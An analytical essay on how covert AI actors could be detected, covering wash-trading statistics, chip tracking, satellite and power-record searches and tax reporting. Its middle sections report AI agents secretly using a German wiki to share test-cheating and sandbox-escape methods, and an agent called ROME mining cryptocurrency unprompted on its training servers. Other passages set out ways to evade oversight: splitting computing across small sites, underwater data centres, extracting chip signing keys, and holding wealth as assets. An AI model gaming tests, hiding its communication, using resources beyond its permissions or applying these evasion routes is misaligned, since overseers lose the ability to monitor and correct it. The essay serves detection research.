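Software has posed as human traders on a large scale on cryptocurrency exchanges. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for trades in which someone sells to themselves to make a market look busy. Exchanges had a reason to fake trades this way because a popular website ranked them by trading volume, and a higher ranking brought them customers. The exchanges were inventing activity rather than hiding it, but they still needed programs whose trades looked like those of many different people.

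The data cover about 448 million trades in four currencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges had a New York licence, which requires audits and compliance systems. Of the 26 unregulated exchanges, ten had a lot of web traffic and 16 had less.

Cong and colleagues compared the first digits of trade sizes on each exchange with Benford's law. They also checked whether trades clustered at round sizes, because people like round numbers. On one licensed exchange, 16.4% of the trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while no unrounded size in that range accounted for more than 2.5%. Finally, they checked whether the largest trades followed the pattern seen in ordinary markets, where the chance that a trade exceeds a size $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. At $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, trades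 above four times a given size are one-eighth as common as trades above that size.

The licensed exchanges passed every test. Among the busier unregulated exchanges, 20% violated Benford's law in at least one currency and 30% showed no clustering at round trade sizes in any currency. Among the quieter ones, both figures were 50%. Overall, the busier group failed about 21% of the tests and the quieter group about 62%.

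Some exchanges passed individual tests but failed when Cong and colleagues combined them. The combined test uses the p-value of each separate test, which is the probability of a result at least that unusual if the trading is honest. It adds up the logarithms of the three p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. The result should exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time on an honest exchange. An exchange with p-values of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 would pass each test at the 5% level, but its combined score would be 14.5. (The method treats the tests as independent, which is only roughly true of tests on the same trades.)

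Cong and colleagues estimated how much trading was fake by using the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges as a baseline. They attributed any excess of unrounded trades elsewhere to programs trading with themselves. They estimated that an average of 77.5% of the volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake. The same method gave less than 5% for each licensed exchange, with the other two as the baseline.

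An estimate of fake trading from first digits alone was 16.3%. Cong and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound because the method misses fake trades whose first digits follow the expected distribution. The 77.5% estimate, based on round numbers, could be too high, because honest programs also trade in unrounded amounts. They found little sign that honest programs differ between exchanges, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on which human habit is measured. Round numbers have probably become a less reliable guide since 2019, as more honest traders let software handle the details of their trades.

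On one licensed exchange, 32.75% of bitcoin trades started with 1, compared with 30.1% under Benford's law. Cong and colleagues reasonably counted this as agreement, but a strict test on just 10,000 such trades would have put the exchange almost six standard deviations from the law and flagged it for fraud. Honest businesses differ from the textbook distribution and from one another. To avoid accusing them, an inspector has to tolerate those differences, which gives an imitator far more room than the two-millionths limit suggests.

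Cong and colleagues warned that wash traders might adjust to their tests, and suspected that some exchanges had already reacted to earlier industry reports.

### Synthetic people

Language models are much better imitators than the trading programs of 2019. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built a program that fills in questionnaires as an invented person. It gives each person a background, remembers their earlier answers and writes at a level that suits their education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless respondents and bots.

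These checks are applied to one respondent at a time, so they can't show whether a thousand invented people look like a thousand real ones. In a large group, the pass rate itself might be suspiciously high, like the false meter readings that agree too well. If attentive people failed 3% of such checks, they would fail about 180 out of 6,000, while Westwood's program failed about 12. To use this difference as evidence, an inspector would need to know how often real people fail.

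Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer as if it were various Americans and compared its answers, as a group, with those in a national election survey. The averages matched well, but ChatGPT's answers varied less than those of real people, and the relationships between answers and personal characteristics were often wrong. This was a 2023 model, and newer ones may well do better, but its mistakes are the kind the purchase example would lead one to expect, since it matched single statistics but not the way they vary together.

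In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research* (2023), Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 fabricate data from an eye-surgery trial. Specialists who examined the data found that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that patients' eyesight before surgery was unrelated to their eyesight afterwards. In a 2025 follow-up, Taloni and colleagues gave a customised model detailed instructions for avoiding the faults that forensic checks had found, and its data had fewer of them. A published check evidently becomes less useful once someone can include it in a prompt.

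AI agents may be easier to detect from how they shop than from how they answer questionnaires. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. The models also avoided products labelled as sponsored. A real shop that shuffled its products could look for such habits in its sales. Allouah and colleagues didn't build a detector, and one based on these habits would also flag customers who send an honest AI assistant to shop for them.

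### Sixteen million requests

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had caught three Chinese AI companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models more than 16 million requests. They wanted to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it.

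Accounts averaged fewer than 700 requests each, which is not unusual for a programmer. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the requests for training material with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

| Company | Requests | What Anthropic says gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; technical data traced accounts to individual researchers |
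| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Technical data and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |

Repetition was a more general sign. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers might write such a prompt, but they don't send tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

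To hide the repetition, the companies would have had to send many unrelated requests, because they needed answers of a particular kind. If ordinary customers devote 5% of their requests to a certain skill, a company that wants 13 million answers about it would need to send 260 million requests in total to keep the same proportion. The reseller's other customers already provided some of that cover, but an inspector who looks at accounts separately can still find those that request little besides that skill. MiniMax also made itself easier to detect by moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

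Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. It gives no false-alarm probability and no estimate of how many accounts it missed. Much of the evidence that tied the accounts to particular companies came from payment and connection records, which imitating human behaviour wouldn't change.

### Why copies err alike

The distillation campaigns repeated themselves because a few people had written the prompts. Copies of a language model also repeat themselves, because they run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Given the same text, they assign the same probabilities to each possible next word. Their instructions, their memories and the random choice of each word make them differ, but a tendency in the weights shows up in all of them.

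If people use a certain odd phrase in one message out of 1,000 and a model uses it in one out of 100, a single message with the phrase proves very little. But the phrase will appear about once in 1,000 messages from people and about ten times in 1,000 from copies of the model. An inspector who raises the alarm at five or more appearances has a false-alarm probability of 0.4% and a detection probability of 97%. When the inspector added up many accounts, an error shared by all the honest accounts made detection harder. Here the copies share a habit that honest people don't, so every extra copy adds to the evidence.

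Switching between models might help a hidden actor less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

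Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study cyberattacks by AI agents, expect the opposite problem. Conventional malware runs the same routine on every machine, so one signature can identify every copy. They think agents that adapt at each step will vary their behaviour more, and that any signature will go out of date sooner. This is more a forecast than a measurement, and agents could vary their tactics while keeping the same turns of phrase. An inspector should still expect to update a list of fingerprints.

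The bigger difficulty may be that honest people use the same models. If a shopkeeper lets a model answer his emails, his messages will also contain the phrases the model tends to use. A fingerprint in the weights can identify the model that wrote a message, but linking the message to one group of agents requires something more specific, such as an odd username or a task nobody else would have.

### Messages on a German wiki

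Investigators had such specific clues in September 2026, when researchers reported that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, into a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months, in which the agents shared ways to cheat on tests that OpenAI was giving them. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they signed with 3,700 different names. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

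These agents made little effort to look human. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity began in May but came to light only in late August, when two researchers went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. The wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by telling the others where to find a backup. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, but nobody had told the public whose agents they were.

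After the researchers published their findings, others could search for the same traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Within hours, he was sharing new sites. A volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class.

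Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that other investigators searched for identical strings of data or for messages about the same obscure questions. One of those questions concerned cancer rates in Iowa, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, mentions more than 100 messages about it on simple text-sharing sites. Few human visitors to such sites would want to discuss that subject at such length, so it identified the agents' messages much better than any general sign of machine writing.

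Some traces led to Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, but Axios notes that much of the volunteers' work had not been independently confirmed and that they hadn't linked most of the new sites to any company. The agents were exchanging test answers, not money. A group that traded privately would leave no public pages for volunteers to search.

### Only the caught are known

The false accounts and the wiki messages both suggest that large groups of AI-run accounts can be detected by their repetition. But people can learn only from the groups that were caught, which are likely to be the careless ones.

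Suppose there are 1,000 hidden schemes, half careless and half careful, and inspectors catch 90% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. They will find 450 careless schemes and 25 careful ones, and miss the other 525. About 95% of the known cases will be careless, so anyone who studied only those might conclude that hidden actors almost always make obvious mistakes, when only half do.

Studies that begin with a complete list avoid this error. Cong and colleagues tested every exchange in their sample, whether or not anyone suspected it, and Westwood knew exactly how many of his respondents were fake. Neither Anthropic nor the volunteers had such a list. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

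Further searching does uncover more incidents. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records because of the earlier reports. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found edits and failed attempts to misuse its tools, which it attributed to OpenAI's agents, and that it was concerned by how much effort the investigation had taken. Few websites have the resources to search as thoroughly. Developers can search their own logs with less effort. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. But the framework is voluntary, and a company can report only what it has noticed.

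When several teams search for the same thing, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how much they have all missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Satter and Seetharaman report that one investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. If 12 sites were on both lists (an invented figure), Von Arx's group would have found two thirds of the other investigator's sites. Its 23 sites would then be about two thirds of a total of roughly 35. This calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, but they weren't, because many investigators started from the names and phrases on the German wiki. Agents that used other names and phrases would be missing from both lists, and the estimate would be too low.

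## Which physical traces of computing are hardest to hide?

A group of AI agents that leaves no odd usernames or repeated phrases on public websites still has to run on chips. Inspectors can try to track where those chips are made, who owns them, where they are housed, and how much heat they give off and electricity they use. Imitating human customers better doesn't reduce these traces, because the disguise itself requires more computing. But a trace helps only if it stands out from ordinary business, which often depends on how much computing the hidden actor keeps in one place.

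Analysts measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large numbers since 2023. With the rest of the server and the cooling included, each H100 draws roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need roughly 10 to 15 megawatts (MW).

### Counting chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that an inspector would have to watch. A count at those factories would include every new chip, even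 those that later went to small sites, and a hidden actor could falsify it only with help from inside one of the companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories will stay infeasible for the next few years. Even if small ones became possible, they would be easier to find than the sites they supplied.

For now, analysts work from sales figures. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest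 hidden cluster.

The limit is less certain than it looks, because nobody traced the 15.7 million chips to their owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, Nvidia has said its biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between them using financial analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit what the companies say they spend. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%. Nvidia sold roughly 2.7 million chips of one generation in 2024. Two percentage points of that would be 54,000 chips, enough for five sites of 10,000. If the 15.7 million were 5% too high, another 785,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Epoch AI also doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

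An untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden, though. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies among the other important chip owners. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centres, and there are dozens of other such companies.

Knowing who owns AI chips does not reveal who uses them. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out under contracts that are often secret. If a hidden actor rented a few hundred chips under a false name, the ownership data would count those chips only as part of a cloud company's stock.

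### What a satellite can see

Chips turn their electricity into heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of data centres lists cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation as features to look for in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity from the size and number of the fans, then uses it to estimate the power and, from that, the number of chips. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimates its capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implies. Most estimates are rougher, but about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

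Smaller sites use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 m², and 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
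| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and might fail below that. The figure comes from a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that detected half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies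 may do better.

They give no false-alarm probability for the program, and an inspector searching a whole country would need one. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 candidate buildings, the inspector would have to visit 1,000 buildings needlessly.

The test also involved data centres that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Even without disguise, some data centres lack the usual sign, which is fans outside the building. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard design has no obvious outside fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

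Epoch AI's search has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten say it had located 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, while Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46% of AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). But it usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or earlier research, then confirms it with images and permits. Companies that want customers and investors freely disclose such information. Even so, Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres under 100 MW, which is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit.

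Once an inspector has found a site, its heat can show whether it is operating. In 2025 the British company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Texas. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, and SatVu says it reveals activity in near real time. Such an image helps to check a claim that a data centre is idle, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of computing from another.

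### Power records

A data centre uses about the same amount of electricity at three in the morning as at noon, unlike most shops and offices. An electricity company could search its records for such flat loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten ask how many innocent customers the search would flag.

The list of sites that draw at least 10 MW is manageable. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also belong on the list. A hidden 100 kW site is one of millions of American businesses of similar size, many of which have refrigerators or telephone equipment that run constantly.

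Investigating only buildings that look suspicious in both power records and satellite images reduces false alarms, because different innocent buildings look suspicious in each. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of the 100,000 buildings, and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only about ten. But requiring both flags also misses more hidden sites. If each method independently caught 80% of them, both would flag only 64%.

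The inspector controls the satellite, but the electricity company keeps the power records and may not share them if it is in another country. A hidden actor can also avoid these records by generating its own electricity. Generating electricity leaves other traces, such as fuel deliveries or solar panels, but nobody has estimated how well an inspector could use them to find AI chips.

The amount of computing that fits under a limit set in megawatts also grows each year. On its *Google Omaha* page, Epoch AI estimated that the whole site had 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW in September 2026, and projected 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing per 10 MW would rise from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to about 22,900. A satellite search that still could not detect sites below 10 MW would then miss sites with nearly three times as much computing.

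### Follow the chips or search for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips, mainly because developers are learning to train one model across many distant sites. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites of 5,000, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide it fairly easily. Even if the split raised the cost of training by 30%, a government could still afford it.

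Most data centres do no AI work. In 2024, other computing accounted for more than 80% of the industry's electricity use, and some of it ran classified government networks that no country would want foreigners to inspect. Inspectors who searched for data centres would spend most of their time in the wrong ones and would still have to count chips.

Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. But existing chips include the million or so with no known owner, enough to fill 100 sites at the size where satellite detection becomes unreliable, or 10,000 sites the size of a container.

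Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme that might locate future chips. Servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The scheme's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and leave another machine at the declared address to reply.

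*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six kinds of check so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the rest. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues would use satellite images only as a supplement because they consider them less robust.

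The technical checks need years of development, and an inspector has to reach a chip before attaching a meter to it. For hidden sites, that leaves mostly the checks that involve people. The success of these checks depends on how many accomplices know the secret and how loyal they are. A government project with thousands of engineers is vulnerable to such checks, but an AI system that paid two technicians to look after a container of servers would be much less so.

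### Data centres on the seabed

Putting a data center underwater would hide its fans and building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a leading model under the sea on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that the project would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed capsules of a size that nobody has yet shown to work.

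The heat would probably not give it away. If a site releases heat at a rate $P$ into a current, the water warms by about

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{C\,v\,w\,d}$$

where $C$ is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), $v$ is the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the site and $d$ the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and mixing over 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C. Natural variation in sea temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5°C even in calmer oceans, and coastal currents are usually faster than that, so the site would stay below the noise floor. In a lake, where water hardly moves, 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might notice.

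Sound carries farther, and a floating microphone could pick up the fixed-pitch hum of the site's transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch, and an inspector would generally need permission to listen because a country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast.

Building and repairing an underwater site would be much harder to conceal. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables this large. Inspectors can track these ships. Large training runs also need constant attention. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state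 could manage this underwater, and that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier.

Maintenance is a less serious problem for a hidden AI business than for hidden training, because when thousands of copies of an AI system serve separate customers, a broken server stops only the copies running on it. Microsoft left 864 servers underwater in a sealed capsule off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. Those servers contained no AI chips, so the comparison is imperfect. But a hidden business has little reason to put its servers at sea, since it can use small sites on land that satellites already miss.

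### Covert miners

Bitcoin miners have been hiding computers from governments for years. They run machines day and night to solve numerical puzzles and receive new coins when they succeed. Like a hidden AI business, a mine uses electricity to make money and needs few staff.

In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry said the national electricity company had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit, roughly $1.1 billion, to illegal cryptocurrency miners since 2020. It had identified 13,827 premises, an average loss of about $80,000 each. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy enough electricity to run a 100 kW load for 11 months. So these were mostly small sites, about the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider indistinguishable from other businesses.

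The miners stood out because they stole electricity. An electricity company can measure how much power it sends into a district and subtract what its customers' meters record, much as a nuclear inspector checks for missing material. Bypassing a meter increases that difference, but a hidden actor who paid for the power would not affect it. Malaysia's success in finding thieves is therefore weak evidence that it could find a paying customer with the same machines.

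The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in certain pools, which are groups that share their earnings. After China cracked down on mining in 2021, its estimated share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to more than a fifth of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had kept working and used foreign relay services to hide their location, and that some of them later became less cautious.

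Anyone can estimate the total computing that cryptocurrency miners do from how quickly they solve the puzzles, and no miner can fake a solution. The miners controlled only the data on their location. AI computing has no comparable public total. Each AI company knows how much computing its own machines do, but an inspector has to add up the companies' figures and can't be sure that none is missing.

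### An AI agent that mined

In one case, an AI system mined cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model that writes and runs software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like mining.

The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals during several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training logs, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. It also found from the logs that the model had started these actions itself. Nobody had asked it to mine, and its tasks didn't require it.

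The firewall recorded the traffic but not its cause. The team used the alerts to decide where to look in the logs, which contained the cause among a huge number of ordinary actions. Most physical traces would not have helped. ROME used chips that the team had already installed and declared, so the number of chips and the building stayed the same, and electricity use probably changed little because the machines were supposed to be busy anyway.

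The ROME case is weak evidence about detecting a hidden actor that knows the detection method. Nothing in the report suggests that ROME knew what the firewall looked for or tried to avoid it, and security software is designed to recognise mining traffic. The report also omits how many chips ROME diverted, for how long, and how often similar behaviour raised no alarm, so nobody can calculate a detection probability from it.

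The agent's motive is also uncertain. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) suggests that the model had decided more money and computing would help with its tasks. The team says only that the behaviour was a side effect of training a model to use tools on its own. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team then tightened its restrictions and changed the training.

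### From computing to wealth

An inspector who finds hidden chips still has to estimate what they earn. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), makes a similar estimate for the whole United States. It starts from the electricity that AI data centres use, calculates how many hours of each type of chip that electricity could power, and multiplies those hours by the chips' hourly rental prices. For 2025, this gave 10.7 million H100-equivalents and $219 billion of computing, or about $20,500 per H100-equivalent. The paper also assumes that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, which raises the figure to about $30,700.

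At that average, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents selling AI services would take in about $307 million a year, and a container with 100 would take in about $3 million. These figures show only the rough scale of a business that could operate below the satellite limit, because a hidden actor might find fewer customers than an established company or use its chips for something more profitable.

They also go out of date quickly. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the computing cost per H100-equivalent fell from about $33,900 in 2023 to $20,500 in 2025, because newer chips do more for the same money. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. After adjusting for the cheaper computing, one H100-equivalent would have produced about 12 times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

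That result depends heavily on how one measures quality. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead uses the list prices of hundreds of models to estimate how price varies with ability and how that relation changes each month. By this measure, the price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the fall came in 2025, in steps as new models appeared, and the price didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's data don't show that the price of a completed task fell.

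If Korinek and McKelvey had used Zhu's 40%, one H100-equivalent would have produced only about 1.3 times as much in 2025 as the year before. Two reasonable methods therefore differ almost tenfold after one year. An inspector can probably tell whether a site could support a business worth thousands of dollars or one worth millions, but not much more than that.

Declared machines can do undeclared work, as ROME's did. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do and let inspectors repeat some of the jobs to check it. The operator would then show that too few unverified hours remain for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can verify 99% of their time. The other 1% comes to 8.8 million chip-hours a year. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs at least 14 million chip-hours, even at the chips' theoretical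 maximum speed, so the register would rule out such a run. But the unverified hours are equivalent to 1,000 chips working all year, which could bring in $31 million at the 2025 average.

Wealth also outlasts the computing used to earn it. An AI system that had made a billion dollars could hold it as shares, bank deposits or cryptocurrency, and manage them with a phone. It could give up all its chips and remain just as rich. If the shares went up, it might even grow richer without doing any more work. Inspectors can use chip counts, satellites and power meters to limit how much work an AI system does in secret, but to enforce a limit on what it owns, they have to find the assets.

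## Which records are hardest to falsify?

An AI system's shares, bank deposits and cryptocurrency exist as entries in somebody's records. An inspector looking for them has to rely on the people who keep those records, and needs to know what those people would gain by falsifying them. A seller who wants to hide income can leave sales out of his own books. If the customer or a payment company also records the sale, he needs their help to hide it and may have to pay for that help.

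### Income that somebody else reports

*Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) cites official American estimates of how much income taxpayers properly declared for 2006. The estimates were 99% for wages, which employers report to the tax office and withhold tax from, and 44% for income with little or no reporting by others.

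*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised experiment in which the Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers, banks and others had reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income.

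The gap doesn't show how much of the honesty comes from the employers' reports, since people who live on wages may differ from people who run shops. The audits can also miss wages paid partly in cash. An auditor can compare a declared wage with the employer's report, but the two figures will still match if neither the employer nor the worker reports the cash.

### A buyer who wants the receipt

Value-added tax gives the two sides of a sale opposite reasons to lie. In Chile, a firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its purchases. Suppose a workshop sells a table to a shop for $60, and the shop sells it to a family for $100. The workshop owes $11.40, and the shop can deduct the same $11.40 from the $19 it owes. If they left the $60 sale out of both sets of books, the workshop would save $11.40 in tax and the shop would pay $11.40 more.

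The family can't claim a deduction, so it has no reason to ask for a receipt, and the shop can easily hide the last sale. If the shop hides all its sales, it has no tax from which to deduct the $11.40. It could ask for a rebate, but in Chile that triggers an automatic audit. The shop therefore loses almost nothing by leaving the table out of its purchases, the workshop saves $11.40, and they can share the gain. Collusion can spread this way from the retail end back up the chain.

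*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested this with the Chilean tax authority. The authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. The median tax payment rose by about 12% at first and by 7.6% on average over four months, then gradually returned to normal in a little over a year. A letter about new features on the authority's website had no such effect.

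Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letter raised the probability of declaring more consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. The increase for sales to other firms was 0.12 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms had mostly been honest about sales that a buyer also recorded, so the letter had little effect on how they reported those sales. That is probably right, but a buyer and seller who had both left a sale out of their books might also have ignored the letter, because comparing those books would not expose them.

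Her second experiment examined collusion more directly. The authority planned to audit 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion, and warned a random half of them six months ahead. The warning made a firm's suppliers 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier, but had no detectable effect on its customers. This fits collusion, because a firm that expects an audit starts asking its suppliers for receipts, and they then have to declare the sales. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, but the warned and unwarned firms it audited were similar.

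A buyer's record deters a seller only if the seller thinks someone might read it. Most Chilean firms kept their records on their own premises, where the tax authority saw them only in an audit. The suspected firms were subject to the same tax rules as other firms, but the rules alone hadn't kept them honest.

### A report sets a floor

Since 2011, American payment companies have reported businesses' card sales to the tax office. Slemrod and colleagues used the tax returns of all sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012, about 23 million a year, of whom roughly one million received such a report. The overall effect on declared sales was small. But about a tenth of the businesses that received a report declared sales within 5% of the reported amount. In that group, up to 30% filed a business return for the first time because of the report, and those that already filed raised their declared sales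 by up to 24%. (They also claimed more expenses, which nobody else reports, just as the Ecuadorian firms did.)

Slemrod and colleagues found evidence that some of these businesses sold only online, so the report covered everything they earned, and that others declared only the reported amount and left out other income. For example, a café that takes $60,000 by card and $40,000 in cash can declare $60,000 without contradicting the report.

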